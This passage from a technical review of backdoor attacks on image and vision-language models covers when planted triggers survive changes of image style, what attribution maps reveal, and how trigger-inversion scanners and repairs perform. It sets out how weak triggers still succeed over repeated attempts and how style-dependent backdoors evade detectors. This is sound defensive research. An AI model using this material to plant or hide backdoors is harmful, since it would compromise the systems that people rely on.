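In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who knows which model the victim will use and poisons 10% of the training pictures, using an image generator to add realistic triggers to road scenes. On 100 photographs of real traffic cones, taken by day and night on closed roads, the ASR was 57%. It fell to 45% with simulated rain, 48% with blur and 49% when something partly blocked the view. Liao and colleagues call these drops slight and note that the model had not been retrained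 on such photographs.

The drops may matter more than that. In their digital tests with the same model and the same goal, the two weakest attacks scored about 47%. If a failed attack would also score about 47% on the outdoor photographs, the cones had a small effect in ordinary conditions and little or none in simulated bad weather. Testing the model on the same roads without cones would settle this.

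In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used fluorescent ink that becomes visible under ultraviolet light as a trigger on traffic signs. They report that the attack worked on physical signs and withstood changes in the environment. Their attacker fully controls training and trains the model on triggers seen at different distances and under different lighting. As with the mud trigger, the attack's success therefore depends at least partly on training the model on such variation.

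### Which features go with survival

The triggers that survived often covered the whole picture, had an optimised pattern, or had appeared in varied conditions during training. The table compares results from the studies where at least one of these features differed.

| Trigger | Whole picture | Optimised | What changed | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with varying prompts (Bai and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Style, to sketches | 99.93% | 99.70% |
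| Noise with fixed prompts (Bai and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Subject | 95.31% | 2.21% |
| White square (Lyu and colleagues) | No | No | Photo collection | Not given | 99.2% |
| Plain patch (Liu and colleagues) | No | No | Task | 99.99% | 0.03% |
| Textured patch on white (Liu and colleagues) | No | Yes | Task | 100% | 88.20% |
| White square on LaneATT (Zhang and colleagues) | No | No | Shadow | 93.88% | 52.29% |
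| Mud on LaneATT (Zhang and colleagues) | No | Partly | Shadow | 94.43% | 94.07% |

In both tests of image style, covering the whole picture was associated with survival, since the blended trigger of Liang and colleagues also covered it all. Full coverage was not enough when the subject changed and the prompts were fixed. A white square carried over well between collections of photographs, so full coverage was not always necessary.

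The effect of optimisation is harder to isolate. The noise that worked on sketches was optimised, but it also covered the whole picture and appeared in half of the training examples, and the attacker controlled the training. Any of these could explain why it did better than the patch on OpenFlamingo. Optimisation is not essential, since the blended trigger was a fixed pattern and still survived restyling.

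There is somewhat better evidence that varied training images help a trigger survive, from the lane-detection comparison and from the OpenFlamingo mixtures that included a few original photographs. In the results with blank backgrounds, however, a uniform context worked better than a varied one. Triggers may survive when training leads the model to connect the output with the trigger alone, and varied images are only one way to do that.

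The comparisons of prompts, backgrounds and weather in training come closest to changing one thing at a time, but none of them changed the image style. The sketch experiment changed the style and used only one kind of trigger. Planting a plain patch with the same ImageNet photographs and testing it on the same sketches would show how much of the 99.70% depends on the noise.

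## What saliency and attention maps show about context

Liang and colleagues based part of their competition hypothesis on heat maps in which the failing patch drew a weaker response than the rest of the scene. The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers make such maps.

An attribution map, or saliency map, estimates how much each image region contributed to one of a model's outputs. An attention map shows the weights a transformer gives to image regions while computing its output, but a region with a large weight can have little effect on that output.

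### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording where one kind of pattern appears in the picture. Class activation mapping (CAM) works on networks that average each grid into a single number and add up the averages with learned weights. The score for class c is then

f_c = Σ_k w_k · average(A_k)

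where A_k is the k-th grid and w_k its weight for that class. This score equals the average, over all grid positions, of the sum Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j). CAM displays that sum at each position, enlarged to the size of the picture.

Many networks don't end with this averaging step, so CAM requires rebuilding them. Grad-CAM avoids this by taking the weights from gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a value in a grid changed slightly. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, give the calculation as

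w_k = average over i, j of ∂f_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

map = resize( ReLU( Σ_k w_k A_k ) )

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a backdoored sign detector classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. One grid responds to yellow squares, with a value of 5 where the sticker is and a weight of 0.8 for "speed limit". Another responds to octagons, with a value of 4 in the centre and a weight of −0.3. The map shows 4 at the sticker. In the centre the sum is −1.2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the octagon looks irrelevant although it counted against the answer. For the same reason, a Grad-CAM map for "banana" cannot show a scene suppressing the word "banana".

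The grids are also coarse. ResNet-50 reduces a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid, so each position corresponds to about 32 × 32 pixels. A 16 × 16 pixel patch fills at most a quarter of one position, so the map cannot separate it from its immediate surroundings.

### Covering parts of the picture with RISE

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, needs only the model's outputs. It covers random parts of the picture many times and records the score of a chosen output each time. The importance of a region r is roughly the average score over the masks that left it visible:

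S(r) = 1/(N·p) · Σ_i f(x · M_i) · M_i(r)

N is the number of masks, and M_i(r) is 1 if mask i leaves region r visible and 0 if it covers the region. The model's score for the masked picture x · M_i is f(x · M_i), and p is the average share of the picture that the masks leave visible.

An example picture has four regions: a patch, a boat, the sea and the sky. Four masks each leave two regions visible, and the score is the probability that the model mentions a banana.

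| Mask | Visible regions | Probability of "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patch and boat | 0.5 |
| 2 | Patch and sea | 0.9 |
| 3 | Boat and sky | 0.0 |
| 4 | Sea and sky | 0.1 |

With N = 4 and p = 0.5, the formula divides each region's total by 2. The patch gets (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70, the sea (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.50, the boat 0.25 and the sky 0.05.

The patch correctly ranks first, but the sea scores 0.50 mostly because mask 2 happened to show it together with the patch. The sky ranks last partly because no mask showed it with the patch. In practice, RISE uses thousands of masks to reduce such coincidences.

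A half-covered picture is unlike the pictures the model trained on, so its score may reflect the covering as well as the missing content. Using more masks doesn't fix this, and Yang and colleagues treat it as a general weakness of tests that remove pixels. It is especially a problem when a backdoor may depend on style, because the masks change the context whose influence the map is supposed to measure.

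### Weights inside a transformer

In self-attention, each token receives a weighted average of information from all tokens:

output = Σ_j a_j v_j

An attention map shows the weight a_j at the position of each token j. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The map leaves out v_j, the information that the token passes on. Suppose the sky has a weight of 0.6 but passes on a signal of size 0.1, while the patch has a weight of 0.1 and passes on a signal of size 2. The sky then contributes 0.06 and the patch 0.2, although the sky is six times as bright on the map.

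In later layers, the token at a given position also contains information from other parts of the picture. A high weight on the top left token may therefore have little to do with the top left corner. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers, which estimates how much of each original token reaches the end. A gradient-based version also accounts for how strongly each weight affects the chosen output.

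### The maps of the failing patch

Liang and colleagues made maps for OpenFlamingo under three conditions, using expressionism and realism as the styles. In the first, the model had learned the patch from original pictures and received originals. In the second, it had learned the patch from restyled pictures and received pictures in the same style. In the third, it had learned from restyled pictures but received originals.

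They conclude that the patch worked in the first two conditions and failed in the third. In the third, the maps still showed some response to the patch, but it was weaker, and they showed a high response to other content. They call the maps CAM in the main text but name RISE in the supplement. RISE is more plausible because the original CAM needs a convolutional network, and OpenFlamingo uses a vision transformer.

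The maps are selected examples. Liang and colleagues do not report how many pictures they examined or what share of the response fell on the patch on average. They also do not compare the photographs where the patch failed with the few where it worked. If the scene produced an equally strong response in the successful cases, that response would not explain the failures well.

The supplement does not state which output the maps explain, and their interpretation depends on it. If they explain the caption the model wrote, the map for the third condition almost had to highlight the skiers and the snow, because a model must have used them to describe a skiing scene correctly. The map would then only confirm that the attack failed.

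If the output was the word "banana", a strong response to the scene is harder to explain. Under the competition hypothesis, the scene lowers the probability of "banana", so covering it should raise that probability, and RISE should give the scene a low value, like the boat in the example. A high value would mean that the scene helped to produce "banana".

Researchers usually rescale each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, which can make a small difference look large. If the probability of "banana" is 0.03 with the sea visible and 0.02 with the patch visible, a rescaled map can show a bright sea and a dim patch even though both probabilities are low.

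The maps are most useful for the second condition, where a clear response to the patch is the main sign that the model had learned the backdoor at all. Liang and colleagues published no ASR for restyled test pictures. The weak response in the third condition fits the small effect that the backdoor still had on photographs.

### How much attention a working trigger gets

A trigger can control a model even when most of the attention goes elsewhere. In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that list the objects in a picture and the relations between them, such as "person beside car". Their trigger, a green 32 × 32 patch near the bottom left corner, was meant to change the relation to "in front of" whenever the second object was a car, wherever the car was.

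The measure was the share of attention that fell on the trigger, averaged over 1,000 images. The attention came from the part of each model that collects information from the whole image to predict relations.

| Model and layer | Without the backdoor | With the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| OvSGTR, final layer | 0.17% | 7.7% |
| RelationFormer, final layer | 0.63% | 0.57% |
| RelationFormer, second-to-last layer | 0.44% | 15.3% |

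In OvSGTR, attention on the trigger rose about 45-fold, but more than 92% still went to the rest of the picture. The attack nevertheless changed 59% of the targeted relations, so greater attention to other content does not by itself show that a backdoor has failed.

RelationFormer shows how much the measured effect of a backdoor on attention depends on the layer. The backdoor increased attention to the trigger 35-fold in the second-to-last layer but did not increase it in the final layer.

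To test the cause directly, Chang and colleagues ran each model on a picture with and without the trigger, then replaced the whole-picture information from the triggered run with that from the clean run. The attack's success rate, after subtracting false alarms on clean pictures, fell from 59.0% and 43.3% to 0% in two versions of OvSGTR and from 43.8% to 1.0% in RelationFormer. Mixing the two sets of information in different proportions gave intermediate results. This is much better evidence than the attention shares, and it shows that the trigger acted through the whole-picture information even in the model whose final-layer attention had fallen.

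### Convolutional networks and transformers

Abad and colleagues used Grad-CAM to compare clean and backdoored convolutional networks on small photographs from CIFAR-10. The trigger was a black square in the top left corner, 8% as wide as the picture, and the poisoning rate was 2%. Adding the square hardly changed the maps in clean versions of GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG. In the backdoored versions, the highlighted area moved towards the square, most clearly in ResNet and VGG.

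By contrast, the maps for AlexNet, an older network, covered the whole picture, and those for the backdoored version did not concentrate on the trigger. Abad and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor's poor performance in AlexNet, which resisted most of their attacks. The failing patch on OpenFlamingo similarly had a low ASR and a response spread over the context. But AlexNet's maps were also spread out on clean pictures, so they may reflect how this network handles any picture.

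Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues found, in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, that maps of convolutional networks missed triggers that did work. In their attack, the trigger is a 30 × 30 patch that is visible only at test time. The poisoned training pictures look like ordinary, correctly labelled members of the attacker's class, but small changes make the network process them as if they contained the trigger.

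They used Grad-CAM for convolutional networks and gradient-based attention rollout for transformers. In the examples they show, all of them successful attacks, the rollout maps highlighted the patch in a vision transformer, while the brightest region of the Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50 did not include it. They then covered the most highlighted region of each picture and ran the models again:

| Model | Type | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
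|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| CaiT | Transformer | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

In the transformers, covering the highlighted region removed most of the attack's effect, so the maps had usually highlighted something the attack needed. In ResNet-50, covering the region lowered accuracy on clean pictures by ten percentage points and did nothing to stop the attack. Grad-CAM had highlighted regions that mattered for recognising objects, but not the patch that controlled the output.

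Subramanya and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of network, but they also used a different method for each type, so Grad-CAM could equally be the cause. The kind of attack also matters, since Grad-CAM did find the trigger in most of the convolutional networks that Abad and colleagues tested, which were trained on images with the trigger visible.

These maps also depend on the trigger occupying a specific part of the image. Subramanya and colleagues repeated the test on ViT-Base with WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image. Covering the highlighted region reduced the ASR from 41.8% to 36.0%, only 3.6 percentage points lower than the 39.6% that resulted from covering a random region. A blended trigger raises the same difficulty, because every pixel contains both trigger and scene, and a heat map cannot separate them.

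### When the trigger stops working, the scene takes over

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the results that come closest to the competition hypothesis. It argues that an active trigger, whether patch or blended, takes up nearly all of a backdoored image encoder's attention and leaves almost none for the scene, an effect it calls "attention hijacking".

In one experiment on the trigger's effect, a picture was divided into 256 squares, which were covered one at a time in random order. While the trigger still worked, the encoder's output hardly changed as parts of the scene disappeared. Once the covering disabled the trigger, the output changed abruptly and attention moved to what remained of the scene. The output for clean pictures changed more gradually, and this difference was used to build a detector.

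If triggers normally cause hijacking, the third condition of Liang and colleagues appears to show a case without it. But the masking experiment by Huang and colleagues counts against reading the map as an explanation. They disabled the trigger by covering it, and the model then responded strongly to the scene as a result. A map of OpenFlamingo could look the same whether the scene overpowered the patch or the model had not recognised the patch.

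The two set-ups also differ in where the patch and the scene could compete. Huang and colleagues studied encoders that contained the backdoor themselves. OpenFlamingo's encoder was an unmodified, frozen CLIP, so training could not have taught it to give the patch more attention. Any learned competition would have to occur in the layers that connect the encoder to the language model, or later.

### How often attribution maps miss a known trigger

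Backdoors are a convenient test for attribution methods because the experimenter knows what caused the output. Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with patch backdoors. Each patch was 64 × 64 pixels, about 8% of the picture. For 100 pictures, they calculated the correlation between each attribution map and an ideal map with a value of 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Their baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the model.

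Most methods did little or no better than the edge detector. Five were modestly better on average. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

RISE was not among the 16 methods, but it works on the same principle as occlusion, so this result counts somewhat in its favour. However, Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with small features and with sets of features. The patch that failed on OpenFlamingo had one-sixteenth the area of theirs, and a rule that combines the patch with the surrounding style would involve a set of features.

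The test may be too strict for two of the four patch backdoors, which worked only on one kind of object. For example, a green star made the network call a wallet an orangutan, but other objects with the star kept their correct labels in training. The wallet is therefore part of the cause and a good map should highlight it, but a perfect score in this test requires a map that ignores the wallet.

Yang and colleagues scored nine methods, including some of those 16, on backdoored ResNet-18 networks. They replaced the pixels each method highlighted with the same pixels from the untriggered copy of the picture, which disturbs the picture less than black squares do. If a map is good, replacing a few pixels should stop the attack. The two methods based on class activation maps, including Grad-CAM, generally did worse than methods that calculate a separate value for each pixel.

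The same method also gave different results depending on small choices in the set-up, such as whether to keep the sign of each value or only its size, and whether to explain the model's raw score or the probability calculated from it. More surprisingly, the methods were no better at locating more visible triggers. If a map barely highlights a conspicuous patch, that is therefore weak evidence that the patch had little influence.

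Yang and colleagues left occlusion methods, which cover parts of the picture, out of their benchmark because earlier work had found them unreliable and slow, but occlusion did best in the benchmark by Casper and colleagues. Neither benchmark included RISE or a captioning model, and neither tested a trigger that had stopped working.

An attacker can also make maps misleading on purpose. In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2022) trained networks whose maps highlighted the wrong region while their predictions stayed nearly the same.

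### Two causes that produce the same map

Even a perfect map might not show why the patch failed. In the earlier toy example, the score z for "banana" in a photograph is −2, a probability of 12%, under both explanations. If the patch depends on style, it adds 4 and the scene subtracts 6. If the scene is unusually strong in photographs, the patch adds 9 and the scene subtracts 11.

RISE and occlusion cover one part of the image at a time. When the patch is covered, the probability of "banana" falls almost to zero in both cases. When the scene is covered instead, it rises to 98% in the first case and above 99.9% in the second. In both cases, the map for "banana" would therefore show that the patch raises the probability and the scene lowers it, while the map for the ordinary caption would show a bright scene and a dim patch.

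Covering the scene with plain grey is therefore a weaker test than it seems, because in this example it restores the attack in either case. That result would show that the scene matters, which few people doubt, but not that the scene causes the difference between styles.

### Moving the same patch between backgrounds

A better test compares the patch's effect in the two styles. An experimenter could paste the patch at the same position in a photograph and its restyled copy, and record the probability of "banana" in each image with and without the patch. The table gives the toy example's predictions, with z in brackets.

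| Picture | The patch depends on style | The scene is stronger in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Restyled, no patch | 0.2% (−6) | 0.2% (−6) |
| Restyled, patch | 95% (3) | 95% (3) |
| Photograph, no patch | 0.2% (−6) | 0.002% (−11) |
| Photograph, patch | 12% (−2) | 12% (−2) |

In the restyled picture, adding the patch raises z by 9 in both columns. In the photograph, it raises z by 4 if the patch depends on style and by 9 if the scene is stronger. The ASR is 12% in both cases, so it cannot show this difference. The experimenter would have to read the probability p of "banana" directly from the model, because 0.002% is too small to measure by counting captions. The score is then z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

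Real models may not add up evidence this simply, so the experimenter should vary the details. Moving the patch from sky to grass within one photograph would show how much the immediate surroundings matter. If the effect varied as much within photographs as between styles, it would be wrong to attribute it to style.

When an experimenter covers context instead, the test needs a control like the random region that Subramanya and colleagues covered. If hiding the part of the scene that is brightest on the map restores the "banana" prediction no more often than hiding an equally large dim part, the map does not show what suppressed the patch's effect. Repeating the test with different fillings, such as grey, blur and pieces of other photographs, would show whether the result comes from the missing content or from the filling.

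### Changing the model's internal signals

An experimenter can also intervene inside the model. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for the internal signal that a trigger produces. They ran pairs of pictures, with and without the trigger, through backdoored image classifiers and averaged the difference in activations, the numbers inside the network at a given layer:

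r = average of (activations with the trigger − activations without it)

The result r is a direction, meaning a pattern of change in the activations. Across 33 models, adding it to clean pictures made the models assign 93.7% of them to the attacker's class. Subtracting it from triggered pictures raised the share classified correctly from 2.1% to 53.8%. When Karayalçin and colleagues instead removed the direction from the models' weights, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy only dropped from 82.8% to 82.0%. Only the blended attack on the CIFAR-100 data set still worked after the removal.

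These interventions show that the direction carried the backdoor in most of the models. The experiments did not change the image style. The method requires knowing the trigger, but an experimenter studying a planted patch always knows it.

The same approach could separate the two explanations for OpenFlamingo. The experimenter would calculate r from restyled pictures, in the layers that Liang and colleagues trained, and measure how much of r the patch produces in photographs. If it produces much less than in restyled pictures, the model does not recognise the patch well outside its training style. If it produces about the same amount, the model still recognises the patch, but something later in its processing outweighs that signal.

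Adding r to photographs without the patch would check the answer. In the toy example this adds 9 to z, which gives 95% if the patch depends on style and 12% if the scene is stronger. The added signal should be as strong as the change that the patch causes in restyled pictures, because a large enough signal might produce "banana" in any picture. The experimenter should also try adding signals of the same size in random directions.

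## What style dependence means for finding backdoors

After OpenFlamingo learned its backdoor from expressionist pictures, the patch worked on only 7.68% of COCO photographs. Testing the model only on photographs would support the conclusion that the patch is unreliable on them, but not that the model is safe or has no backdoor.

The model can still have a backdoor, because the same patch may work on almost every expressionist picture. A model without a backdoor can also be unsafe. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, found that honestly trained models sometimes learn false shortcuts. An attacker may be able to exploit these much like a planted trigger.

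### What a success rate of 7.68% allows

If each triggered picture succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n pictures is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.0768 and n = 50, the chance of at least one success is about 98%. The patch will usually fail on any particular picture, but an attacker who can try 50 and needs only one success will almost always get it. On average, about four of the 50 will succeed. A detector that flags a model only if most triggered pictures give the attacker's output would need 26 successes, so it would almost never flag this model, even if the detector already had the right patch.

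The patch does not cause all of these successes. Some COCO photographs show bananas, and attacks that had failed to plant a backdoor still had an ASR of about 0.7%. At that rate, 50 photographs would produce at least one caption with a banana about 30% of the time. Subtracting this background rate leaves about 7 percentage points for the patch, which still gives a 97% chance of at least one success in 50 photographs. The 0.7% comes from other models, so running this model on the same photographs without the patch would give a better estimate of the background rate.

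The calculation also assumes that the pictures are independent. If the patch always works on some scenes and never on others, it may work on all 50 frames from one fixed camera or on none of them, so the chance of at least one success stays near 7.68%.

The defender usually knows neither the patch nor the attacker's chosen output. A defender who knew the patch could use a lower threshold, such as three or more banana captions in 50 photographs. That would occur about 75% of the time with the patch and about 0.5% of the time at the background rate.

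### Other triggers for the same model

Even if the attacker's own patch works poorly, another pattern may work well. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, planted patch backdoors in ImageNet classifiers, then used the finished models to look for substitute triggers, without the original patch or the training data. On one five-class model, the original patch had an ASR of 72.6% and the best substitute reached 89.2%. Similar patterns had little effect on classifiers without a backdoor.

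The method relied on people to pick out suspicious regions in altered pictures. In a small study, five participants who used it distinguished backdoored classifiers from clean ones with 89% accuracy, compared with 52% for five others who used saliency maps.

Sun and colleagues did not change the image style, so we can't infer from their work that the OpenFlamingo patch has a good substitute on photographs. But other patterns can have a higher ASR than the attacker's own patch.

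### How trigger inversion works

Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that sends many pictures to one output. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, designed a version for CLIP models that an outside company has adapted by prompt learning, the set-up that Bai and colleagues had attacked. The defender needs the model's weights, a list of classes and some unlabelled pictures. The search has five steps:

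1. Choose a class c and start with a random pattern δ that changes each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels.
2. Add δ to a batch of pictures and calculate the margin, which is the score of class c minus the highest score of any other class.
3. Adjust δ to increase the average margin, keeping every pixel within the limit.
4. After about 32 adjustments, add δ to new pictures and count how many the model assigns to c.
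5. Repeat the search for every class and flag the model if one class stands out.

In symbols, the search maximises

average over x of [ score_c(x + δ) − max over k ≠ c of score_k(x + δ) ]

Comparing the classes is essential, because a search can find an effective pattern in a clean model too. Jindal and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse, an older method that looks for the smallest patch that works. On one data set, its patterns for the attacker's class worked on over 99% of pictures whether or not the model had a backdoor.

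CLIP-Inspector scores each class by

S(c) = z_ASR(c) − z_loss(c)

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the average over all classes, and the loss is minus the average margin. A class scores high if its pattern works unusually often and was unusually easy to find. The method then standardises these scores again and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

### Searching in the wrong style

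A defender might search with photographs when the model learned its backdoor from expressionist pictures. In the earlier toy example, the patch raises the probability of "banana" in a photograph to only 12%. The search may well find the patch, since it raises the score, but most photographs will still get an ordinary caption. A detector that uses only ASR would therefore reject the patch. One that also uses the margin might detect that the patch shifts "banana" much more than other outputs.

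The search might also find a different pattern that covers the whole picture and imitates both the patch and some expressionist texture, which could supply the missing part of the rule. A search limited to small patches probably couldn't supply it.

Mixing styles in a single pool of pictures can still make a trigger that is strong in one style look weak. If a patch works on 95% of paintings and 8% of photographs, its ASR in a pool with one painting for every four photographs is about 25%. Searching each style separately would avoid this.

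Lowering the threshold for attack success rate (ASR) enough to catch style-dependent backdoors would produce many false alarms unless the detector also used other evidence. In work on object detectors that Reese and colleagues describe, some adversarial patches worked more than 50% of the time on clean models, while patterns recovered from backdoored models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time.

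### Searching with unrelated pictures

Jindal and colleagues tested whether a defender needs pictures like the training data to find a backdoor. For each of ten data sets, they trained one clean model and four models with different backdoors. They then used CLIP-Inspector to search all 50 models, using 1,000 photographs that showed none of the candidate classes. It correctly judged 38 of the 40 backdoored models and nine of the ten clean ones, or 47 in total. Calling every model backdoored would have given 40 correct answers, so the result for clean models is very important, but it is based on only ten models.

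For one attack, the patterns recovered from unrelated photographs worked on 95.3% of pictures on average, compared with 98.6% for patterns recovered from the model's own data set. The largest drop was from 99.0% to 83.7%, on pictures of human actions. The number of pictures used in the search mattered more, since the average fell to about 60% with only 100 pictures.

These pictures were "out-of-distribution" because they showed other subjects. The experiments did not test changes in image style. None of the four attacks used a compact patch; three changed the whole picture, and the fourth changed about 3% of the pixels.

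That fourth attack's trigger had an ASR of only 19.9% on the ImageNet model and 30.5% on a scene-recognition model, yet CLIP-Inspector identified the attacker's class in both. A weak trigger therefore does not always hide a backdoor, presumably because the search can find a stronger pattern than the attacker's. However, this trigger was weak because it changed so few pixels, and a backdoor that is weak because of style might behave differently.

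In another test, the backdoor responded to the exact trigger but much less to near copies. Jindal and colleagues report that their method still found eight of ten such backdoors. They rejected one recovered pattern because its ASR was 31%, below the 50% minimum, although the class's anomaly score was 8.97, far above the threshold of 2. The same minimum would rule out a second model, whose recovered pattern had an ASR of 31.5%, leaving seven detections. In both cases, applying the minimum meant discarding strong evidence of a backdoor.

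### Scanning without a known trigger or clean data

A classifier should be unsure about pictures unlike its training data. With ten classes, its highest probability for such a picture should be around 10%. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2024), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, built a scanner called TRODO on this idea. It makes small changes to unfamiliar pictures to raise the model's confidence in any class, then calculates

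signature = average of [ confidence after the change − confidence before ]

TRODO is based on the expectation that confidence will rise more in a backdoored model than in a clean one, because learning the trigger leaves regions where a small change produces a confident answer. It sets the size of the change so that a clean comparison model's confidence rises to about 50%.

TRODO classified 90.7% of models correctly when the defender had a few clean training pictures, which it distorted heavily to make them unfamiliar. With no training pictures, it used distorted pictures from another collection, and accuracy fell to 79.4%. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that unfamiliar pictures work best when they still resemble the training data. For a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, for example, a fish works better than a handwritten digit. Neither comparison isolates the effect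 of style, because the fish and the digit also differ in subject, and the two accuracy figures differ in the defender's access to training data.

Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, removed clean pictures from the search itself. Their method starts with random noise and lets a diffusion model turn it into an image. At each step, the classifier under test steers the image towards one class and away from another. Added noise discourages fragile adversarial patterns. DISTIL then adds the finished image to held-out pictures from the second class, called the source, and calculates

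score = average of [ probability of target class − probability of source class ]

DISTIL averaged 88.5% accuracy on BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored models, and 81.4% on image classifiers from TrojAI. When its search could also use clean pictures, accuracy on the six TrojAI sets rose by only 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points. Those sets contain mainly patch triggers, and an older method, K-Arm, did better than DISTIL on three of them.

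DISTIL did not test image style either, but style could affect it in two ways. First, the diffusion model can draw only what its training has prepared it to draw. Accuracy on one TrojAI set fell from 82.9% to 74.2% with a generator trained on a narrower set of photographs, although this generator was also of a different type. Second, if the held-out pictures are photographs and the trigger works only on paintings, even a perfectly reproduced trigger will score low.

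### Covering parts of a suspicious picture

Some detectors check each incoming picture instead of the model. BackdoorIDS, the masking method of Huang and colleagues, needs only the picture and the image encoder. It records the encoder's output while covering more and more of the picture, and uses the first three quarters of the sequence. It then calculates a radius:

radius = s × average distance between the first five outputs

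where s is a constant. A clustering method groups outputs that lie within this radius of one another. If they form one group, BackdoorIDS treats the picture as clean, and if they form several, it reports a trigger.

In an invented example, suppose s is 10. While a trigger dominates, the first five outputs may differ by 0.001, so the radius is 0.01. When the covering later disables the trigger, the output jumps by 0.3, which splits the sequence into two groups. In a clean picture, the first outputs may differ by 0.01, so the radius is 0.1, and later steps of 0.02 keep all the outputs in one group.

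The method therefore assumes that an active trigger dominates the output. When the scene affects the output more than the patch does, covering the scene changes the output from the start, so the radius is larger and the method classifies the picture as clean. This is harmless if the patch has failed on that picture. But the method may miss a working trigger in the few photographs where the patch narrowly succeeds, because the scene may still affect the output enough to hide the jump.

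Detection faces a more basic obstacle in OpenFlamingo, because its encoder was frozen and had no backdoor. The encoder's output would not reveal the backdoor even when the caption mentioned a banana, so a detector would have to monitor the captions or the later layers.

Covering the scene might then activate a patch that fails on the full photograph, as in the toy example. A detector could look for captions that switch to an unrelated object as more of the scene is covered. It would also need testing on clean pictures, since models may give strange captions for those when they are half covered.

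Other detectors compare incoming images with a separate collection. Huang and colleagues note that these detectors depend heavily on how well the collection matches the encoder's training data, so a mismatch in style could weaken them too.

### Retraining on restyled pictures

Defences can also use changes in image style. In *ConFoc*, Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava (2020) retrained backdoored classifiers on a small set of clean pictures and restyled copies of them. They made each copy by adjusting an image until its features in a separate network matched the content of one picture and the texture statistics of another. Each copy kept the correct label of the picture that supplied its content. Because copies of the same picture shared only their content, retraining was meant to make the classifier rely on content and ignore the trigger.

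They tested the method on a traffic-sign classifier and on two face classifiers, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark. The table shows results for the smallest retraining sets, which were 3.33% the size of the original training data for signs and 1.67% for faces. "Plain" means retraining on the clean pictures without restyled copies.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after plain | ASR after ConFoc | Accuracy on triggered pictures, plain | Accuracy on triggered pictures, ConFoc |
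|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on signs | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 96.05% | 96.05% |
| Square on faces | 99.73% | 0.16% | 0.67% | 82.94% | 96.09% |
| Watermark on faces | 81.18% | 9.08% | 0.13% | 83.72% | 91.15% |

Plain retraining lowered the attack success rate at least as much as ConFoc in two of the three cases, so the reduction in those cases did not depend on restyling. Restyling helped more with recognising the faces correctly despite the trigger. Both methods need clean pictures from the same distribution as the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have.

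Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava also tested the retrained models on pictures restyled in three styles, one used in the retraining and two new. The ASR was close to zero in all three. But before retraining, restyling the incoming pictures did not stop the attacks, so these triggers kept at least some of their effect even though the restyling altered them too. This is evidence against assuming that visible triggers generally fail in a new style.

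### Removed or only inactive

A backdoor has been removed if the trigger no longer makes the attacker's output more likely in any style. It is inactive if the trigger still works in some styles but not in those someone has tested. An ASR near zero on photographs could mean either. The patch regained effectiveness when Liang and colleagues mixed a few original pictures into the training set, which suggests how easily the outcome can change.

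Repairs that use a recovered trigger have the same difficulty. Jindal and colleagues added their recovered patterns to clean pictures, kept the correct labels and trained the models further. The average ASR fell from 84.4% to 6.1%, while further training on clean pictures alone lowered it only to 64.6%. The remaining 6.1% is close to the patch's rate on OpenFlamingo. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent pictures is about 96%, before subtracting the background rate.

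If a backdoored model is repaired using only photographs, it learns to ignore the trigger only in photographs. The trigger could still change its answers on paintings, because the repair training does not penalise this. A defender could check for this problem by repairing the model with images in several styles and testing it on a style left out of the repair.

### The state of detection in the TrojAI results

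The TrojAI programme began in 2020 and had research teams compete to identify backdoored models in hidden test sets. It measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the five image-classifier rounds for which Reese and colleagues list trigger inversion results, the best AUC was between 0.86 and 0.93. In two object-detector rounds, it was 0.96 and 0.93.

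One team also built a search for attacks like DualKey, which need both a patch and a word. Searching for both parts together raised the AUC on a set of vision-language models from 0.6 to 0.92.

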